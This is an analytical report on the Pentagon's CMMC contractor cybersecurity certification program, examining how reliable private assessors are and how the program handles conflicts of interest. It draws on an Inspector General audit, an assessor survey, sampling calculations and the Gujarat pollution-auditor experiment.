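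Davies announced in September that more than half of the 1,100-plus respondents favored putting the program on hold and seeking "some level of reform". DoD had also held meetings around the country that drew more than 3,000 people.

This shows that the pause had wide support, but not that most contractors oppose certification. People chose whether to respond, and an association with hundreds of members could send a single response. Someone who wanted a short pause to fix the marking of CUI would presumably be counted in the same majority as someone who wanted to abolish outside assessments. Davies gave no separate figure for contractors.

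Internal DoD summaries, which Federal News Network obtained and Hive Systems described in late October, covered 997 responses. Only about half of these, 509, came from the defense industry companies that CMMC regulates. The total may differ from Davies's because of duplicates or because officials had not yet summarized every response.

Respondents often mentioned the price of software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork, and doubt about which information they had to protect. Some named the cost of third-party assessment, but as one expense among several. The Cyber AB's own answer similarly lists five burdens: an outside IT provider, Microsoft licenses for a government-grade cloud, written documentation, a practice assessment, and the work of staying compliant afterward.

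Nearly every side criticized how DoD marks CUI. According to Harper, Davies's office acknowledged that DoD's "inconsistent" marking had created "operational friction". Respondents asked for mandatory portion marking, in which officials label only the sensitive paragraphs or drawings instead of stamping the whole document. If a 60-page contract package contains one controlled drawing, portion marking lets the prime contractor send the other 59 pages to suppliers that have no enclave.

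Others had narrower requests. Redspin wanted standard templates for security plans and a clearer rule on which network changes require a new certification. Universities, which do research for DoD, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to DoD's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

These answers weaken the case for relief. If most of the expense comes from meeting the 110 requirements, suspending the certificate saves an honest company only the smaller part. The saving is large mainly for a company that now feels free not to meet them. DoD therefore cannot fully claim both that the suspension removes a crushing cost and that it leaves security unchanged. Its case is stronger for companies that meet the requirements but cannot find an assessor in time, and for those that handle little or no real CUI.

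### What the task force proposed

The table lists the short- and medium-term options the task force drew from these responses, based on Hive Systems' summary of Federal News Network's reporting. The last column is an inference from the current rules.

| Option | What it could mean for a machine shop | What DoD would probably have to change |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent guidance for assessors | Two C3PAOs would be less likely to judge the same network differently | Guidance and the assessment manual |
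| Better marking of CUI | Fewer drawings, and perhaps no enclave at all | The habits of DoD's own program offices |
| Clearer explanations of which systems need protection | Less money spent on computers that were never in scope | Guidance |
| Credit for work under other security frameworks | No need to prove the same control twice | Probably the program rule |
| New timelines for fixing certain gaps | More or less than 180 days to finish a plan of action | The program rule |
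| A move to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171 | A revised set of requirements and new paperwork | The program rule |
| A narrower restart of Phase II | A certificate only if its CUI falls in a smaller, more sensitive group | Mainly guidance on when to require certification |

The first three options are the quickest, and hardly anyone on either side objects to them. Better marking may help most, because it would reduce the number of companies that need any Level 2 assessment without weakening protection for sensitive drawings. But it depends on DoD's own staff, whom CMMC does not regulate. Earlier complaints did not fix marking, so a new instruction alone may not either.

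Moving to Revision 3 would answer the objection that the standard is old, but it might not save money. Companies that have written their security plans around Revision 2 would have to revise them. Hive Systems expects they will have to do so anyway, because it understands that a government-wide purchasing rule now in preparation will use Revision 3.

Of the options listed, only a narrower restart would settle who does the checking. Rockwell had described one version to Alspach in July, in which small firms that keep no digital CUI on their own systems could face lower requirements, while large contractors would take more responsibility for how they share it. A machinist might then view the missile-fin drawing on the prime contractor's system and never store a copy. This would suit supporters of certification, because the mandate would still apply where the information is most sensitive, and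 it would exempt many of the firms that Loeffler speaks for.

The list includes neither the continuous checks Davies called for in September nor the abolition of outside certification. By early December, DoD had not announced a decision on any of the options.

### The points in dispute

None of the main parties proposes ending the duty to protect CUI. They disagree on four questions of fact and judgment that evidence can at least partly settle.

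The case for certification by private assessors depends on a C3PAO's result being more reliable than the company's own score. Hive Systems, after more than 40 assessments, reports that assessors interpret the requirements so differently that two similar companies can get different results. Some variation is tolerable if assessors still catch serious gaps that self-assessments miss.

The parties also disagree about whose conflict of interest is worse. A contractor chooses and pays its C3PAO, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. A contractor that scores itself has an even more direct reason. DIBCAC has neither conflict, but it cannot assess enough companies.

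Davies thought there were too few assessors for November 2026, while Travis expected enough by the end of 2028, when the original rollout would have finished. Hive Systems blames contractors that were not ready to hire an assessor. DoD needs more assessors or fewer mandatory assessments if Davies is right, but if Hive Systems is, a longer pause may just let unprepared companies put off preparing.

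The last disagreement is over whether the security is worth the price. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer who followed CMMC from its beginnings for the Professional Services Council, told Washington Technology that DoD had known about the burden from the start and had judged protection more important. "Now I think maybe the math is flipping," he said. The costs appear in company budgets, but the benefit is largely the prevention of thefts, and DoD has published no estimate of how many a certificate prevents.

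## Do assessors reach reliable judgments?

Nobody has publicly measured how often private CMMC assessors reach the correct result. The DoD Inspector General has audited the process for authorizing C3PAOs, two researchers have surveyed 17 assessors about how they choose evidence, and the Cyber AB has released some pass rates. This evidence gives good reason to expect that two teams would sometimes reach different results at the same company, but it cannot show how often, or whether a C3PAO's result is still better than the company's own score.

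An assessment can be inconsistent, with a result that depends on which team the company hired, or inaccurate, with a result that does not match the real state of the company's systems. If every team accepted a written policy as proof that a company closes old accounts, their results would be consistent but wrong at any company that ignores its policy.

### What the auditors found in the files

The Inspector General's auditors worked from September 2023 to September 2024 and published their report on January 10, 2025. They randomly selected 11 of the 48 authorized C3PAOs on the Cyber AB's list and checked each company's file against the 12 requirements for authorization.

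The files met ten of the 12 requirements. The problems were with the other two: each company had to have a signed agreement and code of conduct, and certified staff.

The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code for two of the 11 companies. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing in June 2022, when the organization replaced its computer system. This was probably a clerical failure, and DoD later told the auditors that the Cyber AB had confirmed it now held the documents for every authorized company.

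At four of the 11, the Cyber AB had not verified the certification of the quality control leads, who were supposed to review each assessment team's work. The chief executive said the Cyber AB had not strictly enforced the certification requirement because it did not think the leads needed technical skills. The CMMC program office said it had told the Cyber AB about the requirement, but only orally. This is a more serious failure than the lost paperwork because a reviewer without an assessor's training can see that a report is complete but may miss a wrong conclusion.

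The last problem affected all 11 companies. The Cyber AB had to confirm that each one had a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, either on staff or under contract. For the four assessors and one lead who were contractors, it read their contracts, and the auditors accepted this check. For the seven assessors and ten leads listed as employees, it asked only for a business email address and counted the person as an employee if the address followed the company's usual format.

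The auditors objected that a former employee's email address keeps working until somebody deletes it, and that an address doesn't show what job the person holds. The Cyber AB's check was therefore dependable only at companies that closed old accounts promptly, a practice that CMMC assessments are meant to check. The auditors did not report finding anyone who had left.

### The dispute over idle accounts

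The auditors also accompanied DIBCAC to three candidate C3PAOs in early 2024 and reached their own conclusion on each of the 110 requirements. They agreed with every DIBCAC conclusion at one candidate and with all but one at each of the other two. Both disagreements concerned the requirement to disable accounts after a defined period of inactivity.

One of the disputed candidates had two employees. Its administrators regularly looked for unused accounts and disabled them, but the company had not set how many days an account could go unused before being disabled. DIBCAC marked the requirement as met because a company of two would probably never need to disable either account. The auditors replied that the requirement does not depend on a company's size, and that the company might hire more people. DCMA, DIBCAC's parent agency, noted that the assessors had seen no inactive accounts, but agreed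 that they should have marked the requirement "not met" because the policy was missing.

The other candidate disabled user accounts after 90 days but had no rule for shared group accounts. The head of the DIBCAC team told the auditors that DIBCAC had historically treated group accounts as prohibited, so there was nothing to check. The auditors found no such prohibition in the NIST standard or in DoD's guidance.

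DCMA contested this case by arguing instead that Google's cloud, which the candidate used, cannot natively have group accounts. Employees could still share a password, but this would break the provider's terms of service, and neither DIBCAC nor the auditors had seen anyone do it. The auditors answered that DCMA had not told them this during the audit or provided documents to support it. They asked for a copy of the terms and left their finding unchanged.

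The auditors were clearly right about the two-person company, as DCMA admits. The cloud case is less clear, because the missing rule did little harm if the candidate had no group accounts. But DIBCAC's assessors originally passed the candidate for a reason the standard does not support, and DCMA offered a better reason only after the auditors objected.

Across the three assessments, the auditors disputed two of DIBCAC's 330 conclusions, or less than 1 percent. But a candidate C3PAO must meet all 110 requirements, so by the auditors' reading two of the three candidates should have failed, or one if only the case that DCMA conceded is counted. When a company must meet every requirement, even a very low error rate on single requirements can produce many wrong verdicts. An ordinary contractor can defer this one-point requirement, so the same mistake would give it final status when it had earned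 only conditional status.

The high rate of agreement probably overstates how closely two separate teams would agree, because the auditors heard the same answers and saw the same evidence as DIBCAC. The dispute also shows that a more accurate way of assessing can be less consistent. DIBCAC judged the two-person company by what it actually did, despite a missing number, and that may be the better guide to its security. But assessors who look past the wording will do so in different ways, and a company cannot know in advance which approach its assessor will take.

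The auditors wanted DIBCAC to retest this requirement at every C3PAO already authorized. DCMA offered to email all staff, provide more training, and review a quarter of the assessments from the previous two years by December 13, 2024. The auditors called this insufficient. Their report, published four weeks after the review was due, doesn't include any results from it.

### DoD's reply and the ten recommendations

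The auditors blamed the faults in the files on DoD's lack of a process for checking that the Cyber AB authorized only qualified companies. They recommended that DoD create one. DoD answered that it did not need to, because its contract obliges the Cyber AB to comply with the accreditation standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which covers quality assurance and requires a peer evaluation. DoD added that the program office talks regularly with the Cyber AB and that DoD's chief information officer oversees the contract.

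The auditors answered that the standard applies only to the Cyber AB, although the program office and DIBCAC also carry out parts of the authorization process. They could not verify that DoD was overseeing the contract, and the program office said it did not check the authorization records for accuracy or completeness. They added that the Cyber AB did not have to comply with the standard until December 2026 at the earliest.

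DoD had already moved that date once. The original contract set a deadline of April 30, 2023, which the Cyber AB missed. Someone reported this to DoD's hotline that September. In November 2023 DoD changed the contract to allow 24 months from the start of the revised program. The program office explained that the old date applied to the first version of CMMC. Two years later the Cyber AB still listed recognition under the standard as a goal for 2026, according to Summit 7's *November Cyber AB Town Hall Recap* (2025).

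The auditors' argument is stronger. A peer evaluator might well object to checking employment by email address, but C3PAOs issued certificates throughout 2025, before the Cyber AB had completed the evaluation DoD was relying on.

DoD partially agreed with all ten recommendations. In the table, "resolved" means DoD proposed acceptable action but had not yet proved it had taken that action. The last column comes from a public list of open recommendations kept by DoD OIG, the Inspector General's office.

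| Recommendation | DoD's response | January 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole authorization process for quality | The accreditation standard is enough | Unresolved | Open |
| Confirm signed agreements for every C3PAO | The Cyber AB says it has them | Resolved | Open |
| Set a formal certification requirement for quality control leads | The 2024 rule requires the reviewer to be a certified assessor | Closed | Closed |
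| Confirm that existing leads are certified | DoD will check when it reauthorizes C3PAOs | Resolved | Open |
| Check employment records at candidate C3PAOs | DoD cannot require permanent employment | Unresolved | Open |
| Check employment records at authorized C3PAOs | The same | Unresolved | Open |
| Create a full reauthorization process | C3PAOs will repeat the initial process | Resolved | Open |
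| Make C3PAOs report changes promptly | DoD will amend the contract | Resolved | Open |
| Clarify that the idle-account requirement covers groups | The NIST wording already does | Unresolved | Open |
| Retest idle accounts at every authorized C3PAO | DIBCAC will review a quarter of recent assessments | Unresolved | Not on the open list |

DoD's response on employment records does not address what the auditors requested. They asked DoD to confirm that the people whom companies called employees really were employees, not to make C3PAOs hire permanent staff.

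A recommendation can stay open even after work has been done on it, because the auditors close it only once DoD documents that work. Summit 7 reports that in 2025 the Cyber AB reauthorized all C3PAOs and that every certified assessor and professional had to meet the new rule's requirements. The retest is not on the list of open recommendations, which suggests that DCMA eventually satisfied the auditors, although the list does not show how.

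### What 11 files can show

The auditors called their sample of 11 companies nonstatistical and did not extend its results to the other 37. But they picked the 11 at random, so a rough estimate is possible. If the Cyber AB had failed to verify the leads' certification at four of the 11, it had probably failed to do so at between 7 and 31 of all 48, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That range is too wide to show whether the problem was occasional or normal. The email check, by contrast, was the Cyber AB's regular method for employees, so it presumably affected most of the other companies too.

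The files do not show how well C3PAOs assess contractors, because they date from before C3PAOs could issue CMMC certificates. The only assessments the auditors watched were done by government staff. The program rule has since dealt with the most worrying of the faults by setting stricter terms for quality reviewers. The audit is good evidence that DoD did not properly check who became an assessor, but only indirect evidence about the judgments those assessors later made.

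### How much evidence assessors check

A company may have hundreds of accounts, thousands of log entries and a training record for every employee, so an assessor usually examines only a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. Financial auditors have formal standards for choosing such samples. Therrien and Hastings (2026), in *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments*, asked whether CMMC assessors have anything similar.

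An anonymous survey emailed to 556 certified assessors and lead assessors listed in the Cyber AB's directory received 17 usable replies. The respondents were experienced, and ten had carried out more than ten CMMC assessments.

Twelve of the 17 said their C3PAO did not give them a method for sampling evidence. Half of those 12 said individual assessors made up their own. Only two of the 17 used a statistical model to decide how much to check. Most relied on the size and complexity of the company's systems, their own experience, and how risky the requirement seemed.

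The assessors disagreed on whether official guidance on sampling exists. Of the 16 who answered that question, seven said existing standards contain no formal guidance, while two called the guidance highly detailed or prescriptive.

Therrien and Hastings then gave everyone the same scenario, in which a company with 200 users at four sites says it meets all the access control requirements. They asked what percentage of the accounts or systems the assessor would check. Some would check 1 to 3 percent, and others 95 to 100 percent. Several suggested 10 to 20 percent as a starting point. Some rejected a flat percentage and said they would instead cover each site, each type of system and each level of access.

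Assessors' answers about other evidence also varied. For a high-risk area such as incident response, two assessors would check less than 10 percent of the evidence, five 10 to 25 percent, and two 26 to 50 percent, while eight said it depended. For documents such as training records, some would accept a single example and others wanted every record.

Twelve of the 17 had seen inconsistent sampling between assessors at least occasionally. But 11 said unclear or inconsistent sampling had not caused problems in their assessments. Most wanted some common guidance, and they generally opposed fixed percentages.

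These results should be interpreted cautiously. Only 3 percent of the people invited gave usable replies, and assessors who were already annoyed about sampling had more reason to answer. Therrien and Hastings took up the subject because they had seen inconsistent sampling in practice, so they already had a view. Only one researcher sorted the written answers into themes. Above all, the survey records what assessors say they do, and someone who writes "2 percent" on a form might check far more at a real company after noticing something odd.

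The survey's 17 replies are enough to show that some experienced assessors would treat the same company very differently, but not that 71 percent of all assessors lack a sampling method. Hive Systems, a C3PAO, has reported the same problem from its own assessments. The Cyber AB also seems to accept that the problem exists. In November 2025 it asked a new committee of its C3PAO advisory council to work on sampling, according to Summit 7. In its August 2026 response to DoD, it still listed "inconsistent conformity interpretations" as something it wanted to reduce.

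### What the variation means for a company with 200 accounts

Suppose that ten of the company's 200 accounts are faulty because they let people open drawings they have no permission to see. An assessor picks accounts at random and will recognize a faulty one on sight. If the assessor checks four accounts, the chance of missing every faulty one is:

190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 ≈ 0.813

The assessor therefore has only an 18.7 percent chance of finding a problem. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples. Its last column gives the chance that two teams would reach different results if each drew its own random sample of that size.

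| Accounts checked | Share of all accounts | Chance of finding at least one faulty account | Chance that two such teams disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 18.7% | 30% |
| 20 | 10% | 66.0% | 45% |
| 100 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

All three sample sizes fall within the range of answers in the survey. If one team checked four accounts and another checked 100, they would disagree about 81 percent of the time. The company could pass or fail depending on which C3PAO it chose, even though its security was the same. Limiting access to authorized users is a Level 1 requirement, and a company that fails it cannot get even conditional Level 2 status.

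Even if two teams both checked 10 percent of accounts, they would still disagree almost half the time because they would draw different accounts by chance. An assessor would need to check 51 accounts, about a quarter of the total, to have a 95 percent chance of finding a faulty one.

Choosing accounts well can matter more than checking many. If 20 of the 200 accounts belong to administrators and all ten faulty ones are among them, an assessor who checks four administrator accounts has a 96 percent chance of finding a fault. That is a better chance than an assessor would have by checking 20 accounts at random from the whole company. This supports the assessors who objected to fixed percentages, but targeting accounts works only if the assessor guesses correctly where the faults are.

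Assessors can check some requirements without sampling. They can check all 200 accounts for inactivity by sorting them by last login, which takes seconds. Sampling matters more when a person has to judge each item, for example by comparing an employee's access with their job.

A larger sample also doesn't help if the assessor accepts weak evidence. The Cyber AB says that when it prepared for its own DIBCAC assessment, advisers strongly recommended particular wording and formats for its documents, and it carried out risk assessments "crafted to align with control language and assessor keyword requirements". If the right words make it easier to pass, a company with a good writer has an advantage over an equally secure company without one.

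### Pass rates and missing sanctions

Companies that complete a C3PAO assessment nearly always pass. All of the first 89 completed assessments, up to April 2025, were successful, according to ISI Defense's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), a vendor's page. By July, 269 out of 277 had succeeded, or 97 percent. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026) lists 896 final certificates and 36 conditional ones in February 2026, so only about 4 percent of certified companies still had anything to fix.

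Either lenient assessors or well-prepared companies would produce figures like these. The early applicants were mostly volunteers who could wait until they were ready. The readiness check and the ten-day window for new evidence also prevent some failures. The totals may leave out companies that gave up partway. Assessments were paused often enough that the Cyber AB put the issue on the same committee's agenda as sampling.

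DIBCAC's assessments of candidate C3PAOs look harsher. The Cyber AB acknowledges that some candidates did not pass, and one that complained to the hotline had failed 23 of the 110 requirements. Most of these candidates presumably knew more about security than a typical machine shop, but they faced a stricter pass mark than contractors do, so their results do not prove that private assessors are more lenient.

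There appears to be no public report of DoD or the Cyber AB withdrawing a Level 2 certificate, or of the Cyber AB punishing a C3PAO for poor work. This is weak evidence that assessors do good work, because C3PAOs have issued certificates only since January 2025 and the companies involved have no reason to report an undeserved one. The Cyber AB may also handle some complaints privately.

Public auditors have not tested whether CMMC assessments are accurate. GAO's March 2026 review, which took more than a year, covered DoD's planning and training, its help for small companies, and the Cyber AB's preparations.

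According to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), the contractor Logzone had given itself a nearly perfect score, but DIBCAC scored it at −170, a difference of well over 250 points. This is strong evidence against trusting every self-assessment, though it does not show how a C3PAO would have scored Logzone.

DoD came closest to comparing C3PAOs with DIBCAC in the joint surveillance assessments. According to Schellman, the C3PAO issued its final report to the contractor, the contractor passed it to DCMA, and DCMA later delivered the official score. DoD could have compared the two sets of findings, but it does not appear to have published a comparison. Because the two teams worked side by side, their findings would probably have matched more closely than those of teams working independently.

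### A test that would settle the matter

The most direct test is to have two teams assess the same company without knowing each other's results. DoD could pick certified companies at random and send DIBCAC to each within a few weeks, before the systems had changed much. The DIBCAC team would need to work out the assessment scope itself, because if it accepted the C3PAO's boundary, it would miss any computer that the C3PAO had wrongly left out.

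DoD already holds half the data, in the detailed results that C3PAOs upload to eMASS. It could compare the two teams' results line by line to see which requirements cause the most disagreement. If DIBCAC visited 60 companies and confirmed all 60 certificates, DoD could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one certificate in 20 was undeserved. Sixty visits would be a lot for DIBCAC, roughly twice the number of C3PAOs it must reassess each year.

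DoD should look at the requirements that at least one team marked as unmet and count how many both teams marked that way. The overall rate of agreement would be a poor measure, because if each team marked 97 percent of requirements as met, they would agree about 94 percent of the time even if they chose the failures at random.

The test should include companies that assessed themselves, and DIBCAC's teams should not know which ones they are. DoD could then compare how far scores fall in each group. If self-assessed companies lost 60 points on average and certified ones lost five, C3PAOs would clearly be improving on self-assessment, however inconsistent they are. If both groups lost about the same, certification would be hard to justify. The suspension need not prevent such a test, because the DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* still provides for some government-led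 assessments.

Two assessment teams can agree and both be wrong. To measure accuracy, DoD could build a practice network with known faults, such as ten bad accounts among 200 and a server missing from the security plan, and have several C3PAOs assess it. DoD could then count how many of the faults each team found.

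## Are conflicts of interest under control?

DoD's rules deal reasonably well with the most obvious conflict of interest in CMMC, an assessor certifying a company he or she recently advised. They leave a more basic conflict in place, because each contractor chooses and pays its own C3PAO. Nobody has shown that this makes C3PAOs lenient. But researchers who studied the same arrangement among pollution auditors in India found that the auditors' reports were badly wrong and improved only when the researchers changed who paid the auditors and rechecked their work.

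### Who pays whom

| Payment | What the payer may want | What restrains the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor to C3PAO | A quick pass at a low price | The quality reviewer, the threat of losing authorization, and a possible recheck by DIBCAC |
| C3PAO to its assessors | Satisfied clients who come back | The code of conduct, and the CAICO's power to withdraw an assessor's certificate |
| C3PAO to the Cyber AB | Easy authorization and mild discipline | DoD's oversight, and review by other accreditation bodies |
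| Cyber AB to ANAB, a larger accreditation body that evaluates C3PAOs for it | Enough accredited C3PAOs to keep the program running | ANAB's standing with its other customers |

The most important conflict of interest is that the contractor pays its assessor. Suppose the machine shop gets quotes from three C3PAOs and asks other shops what each one is like. It has no commercial reason to pick the strictest. DoD needs a strict assessment, but it isn't a party to the contract.

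Even if the shop pays the same fee whether it passes or fails, the C3PAO has reasons to keep the shop happy. The shop will need another certificate in three years. The consultant who prepared it may have 30 other clients, all of whom will ask which C3PAO to hire, so a C3PAO known for being tough could lose far more than one customer. Being strict can also bring in business, since a company that fails has to buy another assessment, but the company can buy that one elsewhere.

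The Cyber AB has a similar conflict of interest with the C3PAOs it oversees. Part of its income comes from their fees, so it loses money whenever it expels one. It also makes the final decision when a contractor appeals against a C3PAO, and of the two, only the C3PAO pays it fees. Travis, its chief executive, seems to have recognized the problem. In February 2024 he proposed involving DoD in appeals (Friedman, 2024, *CMMC accreditation body proposes changes to appeals process, conflicts-of-interest policy*), but the final rule left the decision with the Cyber AB.

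DoD does not pay the Cyber AB, which saves public money but leaves DoD unable to withhold payment for poor work. Under eCFR's *Subpart B—Government Roles and Responsibilities*, the CMMC program office monitors the Cyber AB's performance and can act on problems. The threat of replacement is probably weak, because the rule allows only one accreditation body at a time and a successor would have to build its own procedures while C3PAOs waited.

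### What the rules require

Most of the safeguards are in eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body*, which sets out what the Cyber AB's policies on conflicts of interest, conduct and ethics must contain. The policies bind the Cyber AB, C3PAOs, assessors and the CAICO, and DoD must approve them before they take effect.

| Safeguard | Who must follow it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| No part in assessing a company that one has helped prepare for CMMC | C3PAOs and assessors | 3 years |
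| No work with the Cyber AB or in CMMC after leaving it | Its staff, directors and committee members | 1 year |
| Written disclosure of conflicts | Cyber AB insiders to DoD, everyone else to the Cyber AB | As soon as they know or should know |
| Report of any change in foreign ownership or influence | The Cyber AB and C3PAOs | 15 business days |
| Report of a conviction or plea for fraud or a similar crime | Everyone under the policies | 30 days |
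| Notice to DoD of a new misconduct investigation | The Cyber AB | 72 hours |
| Report to DoD of the investigation's outcome | The Cyber AB | 15 business days after it ends |

The three-year ban is the clearest of these. It covers help with any CMMC assessment, so a consultant who prepared the shop for its Level 1 self-assessment cannot take part in its Level 2 certification two years later. The ban also applies to companies, because the policies cover "individuals, entities, and groups" that provide assessments, so a C3PAO could not get around it by sending an assessor who had never met the client.

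In addition to the specific bans, the rule imposes a general duty to avoid any activity that could create an actual or perceived conflict. This duty is hard to apply because it is broad enough to cover almost anything. For example, every C3PAO has a financial interest in pleasing the contractor that pays it, and the rule is plainly not meant to forbid that.

Both the Cyber AB and C3PAOs must pass a review of foreign ownership, which guards against an owner whose main interest is the clients' secrets.

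Neither section 170.8 nor eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* explicitly forbids a C3PAO from guaranteeing a pass or charging more if the client passes, but other duties cover most of this conduct. A C3PAO must report results objectively and must not exaggerate what it can deliver, and a guarantee made before the assessment would be an exaggeration. A success fee would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to avoid conflicts of interest. An explicit DoD ban on both would still be useful, because a contractor can recognize a guarantee in a sales pitch more easily than a "perceived conflict".

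The rules depend heavily on self-disclosure. Directors disclose their outside interests to DoD, but the rule does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. C3PAOs disclose theirs to the Cyber AB. The DoD Inspector General found that the Cyber AB had not kept a signed code of conduct for every C3PAO, which raises doubts about how closely it read their disclosures.

### A company that both prepares and assesses

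A C3PAO may sell consulting as long as it does not assess the companies it has advised. Redspin, the first authorized C3PAO, advertises CMMC consulting, assessor training, managed services and cloud services alongside its assessments. There is no sign that Redspin has broken the rules. There is good reason to allow firms to do both, because the people who know how to check the 110 requirements also know how to implement them, and a total ban would force many of them to choose between assessing and consulting.

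The following cases show how far the rules reach when a company like this deals with the machine shop.

- **It advised the shop until March 2025.** It cannot assess the shop before March 2028. The ban works as intended, and the shop's own invoices would prove a breach.
- **It certifies the shop in January 2026 and sells it consulting in June.** The three-year ban looks back from an assessment, so it does not forbid this sale. The company would, however, have to give up the shop's next assessment, due in January 2029. A C3PAO that hopes for a large consulting contract might accept that trade, and might be gentle in January to win the contract in June.
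- **It runs the shop's servers.** An outside provider's services form part of the shop's assessment, so the company would be grading its own work. The ban names consultants who "prepare" a company, and a provider could argue that running servers is something else. The general duty to avoid conflicts should stop the assessment anyway.
- **It trades clients with another C3PAO.** Each company prepares its own clients and sends them to the other for assessment. Neither assesses a company it has advised, but each has a reason to go easy on the other's clients. Again only the general duty applies, and an informal understanding of this kind would leave little evidence.
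- **It assesses a shop that a rival consultancy prepared.** Here it may gain from being too harsh, since a failure makes the rival look bad. The shop can appeal, which makes this less of a worry than leniency.

The rule therefore guards well against direct self-review but poorly against exchanges of favors. DoD has most of the data it would need to look for such exchanges. C3PAOs must keep records of their consulting clients for six years and give the Cyber AB any audit information it asks for. They also upload every assessment to eMASS. If the Cyber AB collected the client lists, DoD could match them against the uploads and look for pairs of companies that assess each other's clients unusually often. Neither organization appears to have announced such a check.

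The same rules apply when a person changes jobs. If a consultant who prepared the shop joins a C3PAO a year later, the consultant cannot be on the team that assesses the shop. It is less clear whether the consultant's new colleagues can be. They had no part in the preparation, but they may have to find fault with a coworker's work.

### The accreditation body's own history

The Cyber AB began in January 2020 as a volunteer organization without government funding. Its first serious scandal came that September, when its website offered companies paid partnerships, with a top tier priced at $500,000. Critics called this pay-to-play, because the sponsors could include companies that the body would later authorize or whose clients it would affect. The body withdrew the offer, and its chairman and another director left the board within weeks.

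Even if no sponsor received a favor, the partnerships could do damage, because a small C3PAO that could not afford one would have had reason to wonder whether a sponsor's application was moving faster than its own.

DoD replaced its informal agreement with a formal contract that November. According to Inside Cybersecurity, the contract required a comprehensive plan on conflicts of interest and ethics by the end of March, covering the board, C3PAOs, assessors and trainers. Conflicts remained in April 2021, when Nextgov's *DOD’s Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) reported that several directors also worked as cybersecurity consultants. Critics thought this gave them an unfair advantage in selling advice about a program they were helping to design. The body's leaders said they were working on the problem.

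The 2024 rule partly addresses both complaints. The Cyber AB must show DoD its revenue plans, which now include any partnerships, though the clause does not expressly give DoD the right to reject them. Directors must disclose their conflicts to DoD and wait a year after leaving before they work in CMMC, which makes it harder for them to write a policy and soon afterward sell advice on it.

The rule does not stop directors from running security businesses while they serve. Paul Michaels, whom the board re-elected as chair for 2026–2027, founded and runs an industrial security firm, according to The Cyber AB. This is not evidence of misconduct, and a board without anyone from the industry would probably make worse decisions. But outsiders cannot judge whether a director should have stayed out of a vote unless they can see what that director disclosed.

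Read literally, the cooling-off rule bars a director who leaves the board from working with the Cyber AB for a year. In May 2026, the Cyber AB named Mathew Newfield, a director since 2021, as its chief operating officer with immediate effect (The Cyber AB, 2026). The announcement gives no date for his departure from the board, so the year may have passed. DoD may also see a move from the board to the staff as staying within the organization, which would be sensible because the rule seems to target people who leave to profit from their connections. The rule's wording should make this clear.

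Newfield's duties include "driving growth" in CMMC and in a second program, the Secure Controls Framework. The Cyber AB has to support itself, so it needs someone to do this, but it is also responsible for disciplining C3PAOs, and one of its senior executives now has the job of expanding their market. The Cyber AB has at least had no subsidiary selling assessor certificates since December 2025, when it transferred the CAICO role to ISACA.

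### Has the Cyber AB met the international standard?

ISO/IEC 17011 is the main outside check on the Cyber AB's impartiality. DoD has already moved the deadline for meeting it from April 2023 to December 2026 at the earliest. The rule allows 24 months from "DoD approval" but does not give a date for that approval, so the Cyber AB could perhaps argue for a later deadline.

As of early December 2026, neither the Cyber AB nor DoD appears to have announced that the Cyber AB has met the standard. The Cyber AB's *Frequently asked questions* says "No, not yet" and gives a target of September 30, 2026, the end of the fiscal year. That page is a poor guide to the current status because it also describes exams due in October 2022 as upcoming.

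More recently, the Cyber AB has apparently made progress by moving from authorizing C3PAOs to accrediting them. On November 10, 2026, Redspin (2026) announced that it had met ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard, and become one of the first accredited C3PAOs. The Cyber AB may still not have passed its own review, because the foreign accreditation bodies that conduct that review normally want to see a new body accredit somebody before they judge how well it does so.

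The Cyber AB has brought in the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which Travis described as a "partner/subcontractor" (Friedman, 2024, *CMMC accreditation body brings in internationally recognized group*). According to *Message from ANAB Leadership* (Leonard, 2025), ANAB evaluates each C3PAO and makes regular surveillance visits, and a committee of the Cyber AB then decides whether to accredit it. This is a real improvement on having one organization collect the fees, check the files and make the decision. If the committee overruled an unfavorable report from ANAB, there would be a record of it.

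Meeting the standard would give outsiders more reason to trust the Cyber AB, but it would still depend on fees from the organizations it accredits, as accreditation bodies around the world do. Contractors would also still pay the C3PAOs that assess them, and leniency in those assessments would do the most harm.

### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on that payment comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report the readings. As in CMMC, the auditors needed official approval, and each factory chose and paid its auditor.

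The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers left the old system in place at 240 of them, chosen at random, and changed it for the other 233:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover an honest audit.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and took the same measurements again.
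4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks.

The researchers also took their own measurements under the old system to check the auditors' honesty. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors wanted clients to pass without raising suspicion.

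Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to wrongly report that a factory was within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring better people does not fully explain the improvement.

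That last result is troubling for CMMC, whose safeguards depend heavily on choosing the right people. Background investigations and exams can keep out criminals and incompetent assessors, but in Gujarat the same approved auditors produced good or bad reports depending on who paid them and whether anyone would check their work.

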